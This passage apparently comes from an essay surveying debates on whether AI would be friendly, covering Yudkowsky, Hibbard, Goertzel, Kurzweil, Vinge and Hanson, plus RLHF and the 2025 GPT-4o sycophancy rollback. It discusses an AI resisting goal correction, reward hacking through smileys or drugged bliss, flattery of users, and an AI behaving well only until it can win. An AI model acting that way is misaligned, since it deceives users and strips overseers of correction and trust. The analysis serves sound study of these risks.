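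Cooperation based only on expected gain ends when that gain becomes too small. If an AI becomes so capable that a human favour is worth only 0.5 to it, but it must still give up 1 to earn the favour, the chance of meeting again would have to exceed 2 for cooperation to be worthwhile, which is impossible. Human friends often stay loyal even when the friendship no longer benefits them. Yudkowsky suggested two reasons why evolution might have favoured this. A person who drops a friend as soon as things go badly will sometimes lose one who would have been useful later. People also prefer allies who will not desert them, and are fairly good at judging who would. He did not expect an AI to work out lasting friendship of this kind as a means to its other goals, and thought its programmers would have to supply it.

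### A punch on the nose

Yudkowsky's longest example is an AI that somebody punches on the nose. A human would make a fist before thinking. A young AI, he supposed, might merely note that a fist had hit its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. An AI that knew more about people might work out that the attacker had wanted to damage it, and ask him to change his goals so that he no longer wanted to.

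An AI reasoning from scratch would not obviously think to hit back when attacked. Hurting a human does not in itself get the AI anything it wants. It helps only if attackers take the risk of retaliation into account, so the AI would have to know that the attack was deliberate, see itself and the attacker as opponents, as in a game of chess, and understand how people respond to threats. Even then, it might decide not to retaliate, because a crowd that sees a machine hit a human is likely to demand its destruction.

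Yudkowsky argued that an AI that understood all this might still choose to retaliate, but only when retaliation served its existing goals, and without feeling a *need* to. He complained that people kept accepting this and then saying the AI would give itself the instinct because instincts are faster. He replied that an instinct saves humans a lot of time but saves computers very little. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, so a brain in a fight has no time for long chains of reasoning and needs ready-made responses. A processor running at two billion steps a second can repeat the reasoning each time and lose perhaps 1% of its speed, or as little as 0.01%. An AI with the instinct would avoid that small loss, but it would sometimes hit people even when doing so damaged everything else it cared about.

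This is a good answer if the AI has a clear set of ultimate goals and treats everything else as a means to them, like the one Yudkowsky wanted to build. It is weaker for a program that runs on a disorganized set of habits, which might keep a bad reflex because nothing had removed it.

A machine can play chess well without the motives that drive human players. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Deep Blue had no passion for chess and no wish to prove itself the best. A human player who lost those feelings would probably play much worse. Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions, yet some of its moves struck Kasparov as wonderfully human. A machine might likewise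 keep a bargain or return a favour for years without any of the feelings that make people do so, and an observer could not easily tell from its behaviour alone.

### Selfishness and rebellion need causes too

Yudkowsky applied the objection to unpleasant motives as well as pleasant ones. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so most of the goals it gave people refer to whoever has them: my food, my children, my standing in the tribe. He argued that a mind need not have such goals, writing that "an observer-centered goal system is something that's added to a mind." He imagined asking a young Friendly AI about its own welfare and getting the reply "The welfare of what?" In his view, such an AI would never have had interests of its own, so it would not be giving them up as a saint does.

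Yudkowsky also gave an evolutionary explanation for self-serving beliefs. In his example, four equally able people want to be chief of a tribe. The first admits to wanting the perks. The second promises to do as well as anybody else, which is true but attracts few supporters. The third wants the perks and claims to be the best candidate, but the tribe is good at spotting lies. The fourth mistakenly believes that he would be a much better chief than his rivals, so he can make grand promises without lying. Selection will favour people who make that mistake. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that had not been through this selection was about as likely to develop a bias in favour of a particular tadpole as one in favour of itself. He immediately admitted that this was not strictly true, since a malfunction is more likely to attach value to something inside the machine than to a tadpole.

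The same argument applies to rebellion. People evolved to resent exploitation and low status because tribal politics long helped decide who got food and mates. A machine without that evolutionary history has no reason to resent its servitude. Bostrom had said much the same in the 1998 debate.

The objection therefore counts against Zero Powers's resentful superintelligence just as much as against Lorrey's grateful one. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, says that builders who expect human vices will guard against the wrong failures, and that those who expect human virtues will not build them in. Yudkowsky still applies the objection in the 2025 supplement, where he and Soares reject the idea that AIs will turn on humanity in revenge for years of unpaid work, even though they too think that AI is likely to wipe us out.

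### How a machine without malice can do harm

In a footnote to his 2001 book, Yudkowsky described an AI that manages a city's traffic and has only the goal of reducing congestion. It might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, because it had never occurred to it that running people over was bad. It would have nothing against pedestrians and would not think traffic mattered more than they did.

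*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that a superintelligence could kill people without setting out to. People need energy and materials to stay alive, and the machine might have other uses for those resources. If it harvested all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own projects, people would probably die. Yudkowsky's best-known version of the point comes from the 2008 chapter: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposed safeguards, quotes this line.

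A machine can also resist its makers without resenting them. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of an AI in a car factory whose ultimate goal is to paint cars green. When the factory decides on red, the AI foresees that changing its goal would mean fewer green cars, so it tries to prevent the change, which could look like rebellion. The proposed remedy was to make the AI treat its goals as uncertain and its programmers as a source of corrections, so that it would take an instruction to use red paint as information about what it should have been doing all along.

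These examples do not show that every machine without human feelings would cause catastrophe by default. Yudkowsky warned against what he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, which is to argue that because a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. The argument leaves out why the superintelligence would want to build them. Another of his examples of the fallacy is the argument that an AI could wipe out humanity and therefore would. The traffic controller and the car painter each have a definite goal that leads them into conflict with people. Generalizing from them to all machines requires separate evidence for instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals will all give an AI reasons to seize resources and resist correction.

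### How far the objection reaches

The objection defeats the claim that an AI would be kind just because it is intelligent or because humans made it. Even people who do not share Yudkowsky's fears tend to accept the objection. In *So Far*, a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky's case that unfriendly AI is dangerous, the economist Caplan agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice".

Kindness that has to be built in deliberately can still be easy to build, just as fitting brakes to a car is routine. In 2001 the Singularity Institute's *What is Friendly AI?* estimated that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with making an AI at all, provided that somebody remembered to do it. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky mentioned "vaguely plausible reasons" why the task might be beyond human beings, but he thought it more likely that the problem was solvable and that nobody would get round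 to solving it in time.

The argument that friendly AI is difficult to build needs separate premises, one of which is that human values are too complicated to write down. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a claim that every moral theory so far would have undesirable results if a superintelligent machine carried it out. For example, a machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted things that were easy to provide. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to program a moral theory into a machine, but less serious for a method that gives the machine good values without anyone having to state them.

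In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also stressed how many kinds of mind are possible. He pictured all human minds as a tiny circle on a huge map, and said that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. This is a good reason not to assume that an unknown mind resembles ours. But engineers do not choose designs at random, so the range of possible minds does not show which kinds they will build, just as the range of possible buildings does not show that nearly all real ones have doors.

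The objection also depends on nobody making the machine by copying or imitating human beings. Yudkowsky claimed that human motives do not appear unless something puts them there, and copying a brain exactly enough would put them there. An upload would have the affection and gratitude of the person copied, along with their jealousy and temper. The objection is therefore much weaker against Lorrey's fallback prediction that programmers would base the first AI on the human mind.

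Leitl and Molloy had expected programs to be bred by artificial evolution, but this is not enough like copying to have the same effect. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that the programs would acquire a human trait only if they lived under the particular pressures that had produced it in humans. For self-serving beliefs, these would include a social life, politics, and something like a face that partly reveals what its owner believes. He thought even selfishness might not appear if people simply tested each program on a set of problems and kept the best. In a gloomier 2010 paper, he, Shulman and others predicted that AIs developing under evolutionary pressure would come to value their own reproduction and would rather spend resources on that than on keeping humans alive. The two views are compatible if the 2001 passage is about closely supervised breeding and the later one is about competition that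 nobody controls.

Imitation is a harder case for the critics' argument, and Yudkowsky nearly raised it in 2001 but did not develop it. He expected that before anyone punched a seed AI, it would have read widely on the internet and met thousands or even millions of hints that humans punch back. In another footnote he conceded that a fairly stupid AI might quickly pick up the answer "punch back" from its memories of human literature, but said it might equally try to strangle its attacker, or burst into tears and accuse him of not loving it any more. He treated this as a malfunction in a badly made machine. But an AI that learned its behaviour from human writing could show anger or affection without having ancestors who needed them. Evolutionary biology alone cannot settle whether it would also have something like the motives.

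In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy, because researchers had expected layers of simple units to produce intelligence without understanding why they would. The comparison has aged badly as a comment on intelligence, since the most capable AI systems now use networks of that general kind. He also worried that researchers might build a working mind by accumulating methods they did not understand, and then assume with just as little basis that it would be friendly. The success of neural networks has made that worry more relevant.

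### The criticism from *The New Atlantis*

Keiper and Schulman (2011) attacked the Friendly AI project from a different direction in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, published in *The New Atlantis*, an American journal critical of transhumanism. They accept for the sake of argument that a machine's psychology might be quite unlike ours, and point out that this could leave us with little hope of understanding the machine, let alone of guaranteeing its benevolence. Yudkowsky had already answered in the 2008 chapter that nobody can predict an arbitrary mind, but engineers can choose a design they understand, just as they can vouch for a particular bridge without vouching for every possible structure. This reply is reasonable as long as the builders do understand their design.

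The critics mainly argue that guaranteeing ethical behaviour would first require somebody to "solve all of ethics". They imagine a robot babysitter looking after a child who asks for ice cream. Yudkowsky had defined friendliness as doing what people ask without causing involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of their personal environment. Giving the child ice cream seems to meet that definition, but the robot may also know that fat and sugar carry risks, that too little fat is dangerous for children, and that this child is miserable and needs cheering up. The critics then imagine a gunman about to shoot somebody, where the definition doesn't settle what the robot should do because both acting and not acting would lead to a forbidden harm.

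Human babysitters make decisions about ice cream every day without having solved ethics or nutrition, so the example cannot show that good behaviour is impossible for a machine. It does count against a guarantee of good behaviour, which some Friendly AI researchers hoped for. In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky, Shulman and others suggest that "strong guarantees" might be possible about what an AI is trying to do, though not about whether it succeeds. Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would leave open what the AI ought to be trying to do. They also call human values extremely complicated and propose that an AI might learn them by observing people, asking questions and scanning brains, instead of following a fixed list. Although the paper appeared a year before the essay, this proposal answers the suggestion that Friendly AI researchers had simply picked a few harms and ignored the rest. The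 paper does not explain what the AI should do when the people it learns from disagree.

Schulman took a stronger line on The New Atlantis's blog, where he described the essay as arguing that a sentient, autonomous being with guaranteed friendliness is "a technical impossibility". Yudkowsky had already objected to claims of this kind in his 2008 chapter. He argued that calling Friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, including that of humans, some of whom are nice. He was right that kind minds are possible, but no human's kindness was guaranteed, and Schulman had denied that friendliness could be guaranteed.

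Keiper and Schulman misread Yudkowsky when they suggest that he expected advanced machines to rise so far above human thinking that they would be "utterly unconcerned" with wiping us out. The passage they quote to show him scoffing at robot rebellions begins "Even if an AI tries to exterminate humanity", and in it he rejects only the idea that the AI would make a speech about it first.

Keiper and Schulman also argue that no machine can comprehend human longings unless it has longings of its own, and that a being without longings very like ours "cannot be our friend". They may well be right about friendship in the ordinary sense, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that "Friendly" referred to how an AI behaves and did not imply that anyone had copied the human instinct for friendship. The two sides differ most sharply over understanding, since Yudkowsky thought that an AI might fully understand the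 judgements people make about what is friendly. If Keiper and Schulman are right that understanding requires shared longings, engineers would have to give a machine something like human needs before they could trust it to look after human beings, and those needs would bring back the self-interest that Yudkowsky was glad to leave out.

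## Could an AI be brought up or trained to love people?

Parents bring up most children to be reasonably decent adults by looking after them, setting an example and telling them off when they behave badly. Some writers on AI hoped that a young machine could learn decency in much the same way, so its builders would not have to write down a moral theory. *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* (2011), the republished version of a 2002 paper, compares the two cases. Its author had come to think that pessimism about the morality of learning machines was no more justified than pessimism about our own children.

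Comparing an AI's upbringing to a child's is fair if the AI would learn from it roughly what a child does. Ben Goertzel was trying to build a machine that could learn this way, and he thought its makers would have to design a good deal into it before they could teach it anything about morality.

### Goertzel's "baby AI"

Goertzel (2002) wrote an essay on AI morality while working on Novamente, a program that he hoped would reach general intelligence. Novamente contained a PleasureNode, a rough equivalent of the signals that produce pleasure in a brain, and the program's simplest goal was to keep this node satisfied. What Novamente came to value would therefore depend on what the node responded to.

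Goertzel divided the values he wanted into easy and hard ones. The easy ones were abstract enough to define mathematically, such as creating new patterns and preserving old ones that had proved useful. Programmers could connect these to the PleasureNode from the start. Concern for life and happiness was hard, because a new program would have no concept of either, so programmers could not write code telling it to enjoy people's happiness. They could wait until the program had formed these concepts and connect them then. But each concept would be spread across a large network, and tampering with the network might change the concept.

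He therefore preferred to teach the hard values. Teachers would directly raise the program's pleasure, again and again, when it was in the company of living things and happy people. This would require the program to see and hear well. Goertzel pointed out that humans are born with brain circuitry for recognising faces, which helps them tell whether somebody is happy. Novamente had nothing comparable, and he had put off that work for at least a couple of years. He warned that a system without it might reach superhuman intelligence and never learn to tell whether a human was happy, "let alone a mouse".

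Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, described the teaching as bringing up a "baby AI". Its teachers would show it good behaviour and scold it for bad. They would also spend much of their time studying and modifying the inside of its "brain", which no parent can do. This would be a great advantage if they understood what they found.

He also wanted the design itself to embody moral principles, so that any others would seem unnatural to the AI. He thought Novamente already embodied respect for choice, because it consisted of many semi-independent agents that made their own choices within limits. This is not a strong argument, because a government department also consists of people who make choices, and it can still ignore what the public wants.

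Goertzel thought the rule "Be nice to humans" was too specific to survive for long in an AI that kept rewriting itself, and that a more abstract principle had a better chance. He suggested "Voluntary Joyous Growth", which means maximising happiness, growth and choice. When two beings' choices conflict, the principle favours the choice that would produce more happiness and growth in the universe, so it might often favour a superintelligence over people. Goertzel had no evidence that abstract principles last longer, and he proposed testing this with less capable AIs. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) still thought it unlikely that anyone could guarantee a friendly outcome.

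### What children bring to their upbringing

Scolding works on a child because the child minds being scolded. In *What is Thought?*, the AI researcher Eric Baum listed the desire for parental approval among the rewards that evolution programs into people, along with avoiding pain and eating when hungry. Children also become attached to their caregivers, copy them without being told to, and feel ashamed when their caregivers disapprove. Parents strongly influence what a child learns, but they do not have to create the child's wish to please them.

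A machine without any of this could still learn which actions lead to a scolding, but it might learn only to behave well when somebody is watching. Goertzel's pleasure signal deals with part of the problem by giving the machine a reason to seek praise.

The machine also has to apply each lesson to new cases as its teachers would. A child whose parents scold him for pulling the cat's tail can usually work out that he shouldn't pull the dog's ears either, partly because he knows how it feels to be hurt. A machine that learned only to leave cats' tails alone would also be consistent with the lesson. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for three years over whether enough intelligence would solve this problem.

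### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed controlling machines through their motives rather than with laws such as Isaac Asimov's. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in them as a lawyer might. He believed that intelligence depends on reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeats actions that bring reward and drops those that bring punishment. The builders therefore had to choose the right reward, and he chose human happiness.

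Under Hibbard's plan, builders would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotion, which Hibbard called love. People's happiness would reward these machines and their unhappiness would punish them. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and work towards it.

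His model was a mother's love for her children, because a mother values each child and gives most attention to the one who needs it. He saw that simpler versions could go badly wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die to raise the average. A machine rewarded for being with people might force its company on those who preferred to be alone, so he suggested rewarding it when people wanted to be with it. He thought it very dangerous to give the machine any interests of its own. He also expected the public to support laws requiring machines to love everyone, as it supports safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

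Hibbard, like Yudkowsky, thought machines would love people only if someone built that motive into them. The two men disagreed about whether Hibbard's method would do that.

### Babies, drugs and mannequins

Their exchange began on 9 May 2003, when Hibbard (2003) posted *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* to Yudkowsky's SL4 list and another list for AI researchers. He argued that the Singularity Institute's plans ignored politics, left words such as "valid" and "good" undefined, and gave the AI no values to guide its learning during the long period before it was intelligent enough to work out what friendliness meant. Yudkowsky replied within hours. He accepted that a theory of Friendly AI was unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI, but he was more worried about builders whose definitions did not work as they expected than about builders with selfish aims.

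On 11 May, Mother's Day in America, Hibbard compared the young AI to a baby. Babies at first love their mothers for their touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As they learn more about the world, they connect these simple values to a rich set of values about the mother herself. He expected the same of any truly intelligent AI that began with simple measures of human happiness. He also wanted its teachers to be well-adjusted people who had passed the kind of screening used for those in charge of major weapons.

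Another member, Durant Schoon, asked why the simple values would develop at all, and why they would develop in the right way. He feared that a machine that followed its instructions literally would send out tiny robots to drug everyone into bliss. Hibbard answered that an intelligent AI would learn that drugs bring happiness only in the short term. He also said that developing values was the same as creating subgoals. This weakens his comparison with babies, because a subgoal matters only as a means to the original goal, while a grown man who loves his mother does not value her as a source of warmth and milk.

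Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that a government could enforce. On 29 May, Hibbard offered a draft that would require any machine that could learn and ran above a certain speed, perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, to have human happiness as its only initial reward. Experts in human behaviour would train the program that recognised happiness.

Yudkowsky objected the same day that a pleasure drug would satisfy this rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He added that the AI would appear to work properly as long as it lacked the power to replace people or calculated that it would lose the fight. Its teachers could therefore learn very little from its good behaviour during its upbringing.

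Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness went with family life, shelter, freedom, friends and worthwhile work. He said that he delighted in the sound of happiness in his own wife's voice, yet it had never occurred to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard loved his wife, not just the sound of her voice. If he had cared only about the sound, a good recording would have satisfied him, and his intelligence would have helped him get one.

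A few days earlier, Hibbard had written that "values and intelligence are independent" in reply to people who thought that a machine devoted to human happiness could be no more intelligent than humans. He was right to reject that idea, but the same principle counts against his hope that a machine would outgrow a badly chosen reward simply by becoming more intelligent.

### The smiley faces

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave two short examples of how rewards could fail. An AI that wanted users to press its reward button might end up filling the solar system with ever larger stored numbers representing its total reward. An AI trained to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces. The first AI takes over the signal meant to measure its success, while the second still acts on the outside world but pursues something that its training happened to count as a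 smile.

Yudkowsky used the smiley-face example again in the 2006 draft of his chapter on global risk, this time attaching it to a quotation from Hibbard's 2001 article. On 5 June 2006, Hibbard protested that any superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and would certainly not mistake a microscopic picture for a person. Later, in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he more sharply accused Yudkowsky of imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

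Yudkowsky answered on 6 June that Hibbard was relying on the machine to know what its programmers had really meant. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so it does not review the code and send it back if it does the wrong thing. Turning the galaxy into smileys looks stupid only to somebody who wanted something else. He added that training might not catch the mistake, because a young AI cannot make molecular smileys and so its teachers cannot mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, the smileys vastly outnumber the people frowning at it, and the frowns count for little.

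The next day Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning had to fail at intelligence or at friendliness. If the answer was friendliness, he wanted Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design. He listed six conditions for it, including that the AI recognise emotions as accurately as any human, keep relearning how to do so, and have a model of what made each person happy in the long term.

Robin Lee Powell took up this challenge on SL4, saying the improved AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. When Hibbard distinguished pleasure from long-term satisfaction, Powell said to switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard replied that Powell would obviously never do this to anyone, and asked why an AI that understood people equally well would do it. Powell answered, "Because *I* care about what people say they want," and said Hibbard's AI cared only about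 making them happy.

Powell had found the weak point in the proposal. A con man may understand exactly what his victim wants, which makes him more dangerous. Hibbard's best reply was that people express their feelings partly through what they say and how they live, so an AI that attended to their happiness would have to attend to their wishes too. This is true while people are free to complain, but it does not explain why the AI should respect a complaint that it could permanently remove.

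A later essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, comes closer to Hibbard's side. It points out that if a human proposed to rewire everyone's brain so that they were happy sitting in bottles of dopamine, most people would take this as a sign of insanity. But they would be judging the plan by human purposes, and the dispute is about whether a machine shares those purposes.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

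Yudkowsky gave his most careful answer on 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smiling human, since the two images are plainly different. But he was asking which one it would count as good, and the images alone do not determine that.

He illustrated this with an example. Suppose the AI's teachers show it three human smiles labelled "plus", and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled "minus". It later meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles, three molecular smileys, and some galaxies and nanofactories. One rule puts only the human smiles in the plus group, and another also includes the molecular smileys. Both rules fit all fifteen original examples. There are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, ways of sorting the eighteen new things, and the original labels logically rule out none of them. Which one the AI chooses depends on how it learns,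 and more computing power will not necessarily make it choose the one its teachers had in mind.

Yudkowsky compared this to a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks, but that learned to spot cloudy days instead. He said a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if trained on the same photographs.

Hibbard replied on 15 June that people agree about most classifications, which is how they manage to understand each other. There is hardly any dispute about whether a molecular smiley is a human being. He believed that humans are themselves reinforcement learners, and concluded that a superintelligence of the same general type would classify things much as humans do. This does not follow, because people share far more than a general method of learning. They have similar brains and bodies and similar childhoods, and any of these may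 explain why they agree. (Dogs learn from rewards too, and have their own views about what counts as food.)

Hibbard's better argument was that an AI would learn the human consensus if it learned classifications by being rewarded for agreement with humans. Yudkowsky had already objected that tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement. He had shown that such a failure was possible, but not that it was inevitable or even likely. Nothing in either exchange supports his 2003 claim that Hibbard's method was "invariably fatal".

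### What Hibbard changed

By 2006, Hibbard had given up hard-wired recognition of happiness, and he asked Yudkowsky to criticise his newer work instead. In a 2004 paper, he had described two sets of learning processes that would run at the same time. The first would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed with it. The second would learn how to behave, and would be rewarded for human happiness as recognised by the first set.

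The new design differs from the 2001 plan in a way that matters, though Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference and offered only a footnote. With a hard-wired recogniser, an AI might learn that dolls are not people and still get its reward from them. If the recogniser keeps learning, the AI's understanding and living people can both help to correct the reward. One weakness of the new design is that it counts agreement only from those the machine already recognises as human. If the machine mistook a few mannequins for people, it would count their apparent agreement when judging whether other mannequins were human.

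Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, also changed the AI's goal to people's long-term satisfaction with their lives, with the most effort going to the least happy. The AI would keep counting the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would not kill people who were beyond help. He admitted that someone who could never be consoled might then take up all the machine's attention, and left such questions to democratic politics.

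He wanted the AI to give heavy weight to the future. In a made-up example, a drug adds 10 units of happiness in the first year and takes away 3 in every later year. If the AI counts each year half as much as the one before, the later years subtract 3 × (½ + ¼ + …) = 3, and the drug scores 7. If it counts each year 95% as much as the one before, they subtract 3 × 19 = 57, and the drug scores −47. Weighting the future therefore rules out Schoon's drugs, provided that they wear off or do harm later. But a permanent change to the brain that adds 10 units every year scores 20 on the first calculation and 200 on the second. Powell's objection becomes stronger the more weight the AI gives the future, unless its recogniser does not count that condition as satisfaction.

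### Training from human ratings

Developers of language models now use a method rather like Hibbard's plan of 2001, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same request and say which they prefer. The developers use these judgements to train a second program, the reward model, to predict what people will like, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Hibbard's plan likewise used a program that had learned to recognise human approval to train another to gain it. But the raters judge single answers rather than how their lives are going, and the language model, unlike Hibbard's machine, has already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

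In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Hibbard had warned in 2005 against machines that "pander to immediate pleasure", and a thumbs-up records how somebody feels about an answer just after reading it. He had also hoped that people who stayed "in the loop" could correct a machine whose values drifted, as they did in this case. The model could not have prevented the withdrawal, so the episode did not test Yudkowsky's prediction about a machine that behaves well only until it can win.

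## Would an uploaded or enhanced human be a safe superintelligence?

Hibbard needed a program that could recognise happiness, and Goertzel needed a way to teach a machine to care about living things. Making a superintelligence out of a human being avoids both problems, because the person already cares about others and can recognise a happy child without a definition. The objection from evolution also does not apply, because uploads and people with brain implants keep their evolved motives.

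Vinge called this route intelligence amplification, which covered everything from better computer networks to direct links with the brain. In 1993 he argued that it ought to be easier as well, since building up from ourselves would be simpler than working out what we are and then making machines that reproduce all of it. If he could choose how the Singularity went, he would have humans become their own successors, so that their knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice that occurred.

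Salamon made a similar case for uploads in her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.) She called uploads "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI and said, "They have our values." She added that this had downsides, and showed a picture of marching soldiers.

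Salamon also thought that uploads could provide more time to design safeguards. She estimated that America had a four-year lead in building the nuclear bomb. If a country with a similar lead had uploads that ran a thousand times faster than a brain, the uploads would have 4,000 years of their own time to work on safeguards before anyone caught up.

### Merging with machines

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with AI. Tiny robots in the bloodstream would link brains to computers, and by the 2030s most of our intelligence would be nonbiological. He thought advanced AI would come from many separate projects and end up inside our bodies and brains, so it would reflect our values "because it will be us".

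Kurzweil admitted, however, that there could be no absolute protection against advanced AI. He thought the best safeguard was an open market in which developers move in small steps and customers can reject any step. In a Q&A about the book, he said that protection against a pathological AI would have to come from "a yet more intelligent AI". This leaves open how people would be protected from the more intelligent AI.

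His own figures weaken the idea that the merged mind would still be us. He estimated that nonbiological intelligence doubles every year while biological intelligence hardly changes. If the two halves of a mind are equal in one year, the machine half will be 1,024 times larger than the biological half ten years later. The values of the whole will then depend heavily on the machine half, which somebody has to design. A machine doesn't acquire its user's values just by being close to the user. For example, many people keep a phone within reach all day, but its software still serves the company that wrote it.

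Merging is more reassuring in its early stages, when a person with ordinary human motives controls a modest addition. Kurzweil still predicted in his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, that "we will merge with AI" (quoted in Human Life Review).

### Vinge's doubts about enhanced people

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he had hoped to find intelligence amplification clearly safer than AI, but had not. He said that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have left humans inclined to treat competition as deadly, even though the losers today can often copy the winners' methods and join their businesses. He suggested that a creature built from nothing might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

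Vinge's argument reverses the critics' argument from evolution. Yudkowsky said a machine would not inherit our gratitude, while Vinge said it would not inherit our ruthlessness. Both were right, but a machine without ruthlessness can still do terrible harm, as in Yudkowsky's example of the traffic controller. Vinge wrote only that the new creature "might possibly" be kinder. An enhanced human would at least have some kindness to counter the aggression.

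He also doubted that an enhanced person's sympathies would last. He thought a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so a mind that lived much longer would have to grow. He asked what fellow-feeling it could then have with the person it used to be. It would presumably have even less with people who had never changed.

Uploading a person does not by itself cause this growth. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years. A faithful upload on a fast computer would keep its human motives but be superhuman only in the weak sense. Making it superhuman in the strong sense would require altering it, which might change its motives.

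Even a weakly superhuman mind would be hard to control. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A week for the captors would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to plan an escape. Vinge was arguing against confining AI, but his example fits uploads even better because the prisoner is human.

Vinge (2005) repeated the point about evolution in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference. He credited it to his friend Mike Gannis, though he had published much the same argument himself twelve years earlier. In Vinge's paraphrase, Gannis said that we carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in the backs of our brains and that machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Gannis added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first, which was the one part Vinge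 did not accept.

He proposed two remedies. Since nobody could ban secret military research into intelligence amplification, he wanted much more encouragement for public research. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit from it, because he thought humanity as a whole was already wiser than any individual. He still found the approach attractive because thousands of researchers were already working on it and it might help people keep up with events if the Singularity approached.

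These remedies deal with the sinister elite better than with the baggage. If many people become more intelligent together, each has to reckon with the others, much as people do now. But they would also be competing, and Vinge thought competition brought out the worst in us. His remedies also need the change to be slow, since a single person who got far enough ahead in a few days would not have to reckon with anybody.

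### One willing copier

Vinge worried about what enhanced people might do to others. In the *Extropy* article *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) described how a society of uploads could drift away from ordinary human values even if every upload was a decent person and a perfect copy. He supposed that uploading becomes possible before anyone understands how the brain as a whole produces intelligence, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works.

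An upload could also make copies of itself, which would need no childhood or training. Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist. If somebody offers to pay for a copy, she might agree as long as the copy would find its life worth living. The copy might start out in debt for its own computer and body, provided its wages would cover the repayments.

Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves. The few who agreed would keep making copies until lawyers' wages fell to the lowest that any of them would accept. Many other lawyers would then be out of work, and a large share of those still working would be copies of one woman.

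This could happen quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 uploads and 999 of them never copy themselves. The other one copies herself once a month, as does each of her copies, so their number doubles every month. After ten months there are 1,024 of her, about 51% of the population. After twenty months there are more than a million of her, and the others make up less than 0.1%. Almost all uploads then have her values, even though no individual upload's values have changed.

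Ordinary families can do the same thing much more slowly. Hanson mentioned the Hutterites, an American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. If all the children stayed in the group and had families of the same size, its numbers would multiply by 4.5 each generation. It would take between four and five generations, or about 115 years, to grow as much as the copier does in ten months. Hanson thought the modern world was changing too fast for natural selection on human values to catch up, but that with uploads it could, and he expected it to become a powerful force in history again.

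Hanson expected this selection to favour capable people who would work for low wages and who "value life even when life is hard". Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, and those who copied wildly because they liked the idea would eventually run out of money and lose ground too. The winners would invest carefully and give up any pleasure that did not make them more productive. They would also take death lightly. A copy that ran out of money and lost its computer might see this as no worse than having been too drunk to remember a party. Investors would speed this up by lending to people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay.

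These traits do not include sympathy for people who still have biological bodies. That sympathy could survive if it put uploads at little disadvantage, or if the first people willing to be copied happened to be kind, since a copy resembles its original far more closely than a child resembles its parents. But uploading was attractive because it would preserve the full set of human motives, and in Hanson's future a labour market would select among them.

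### What Hanson thought good about it

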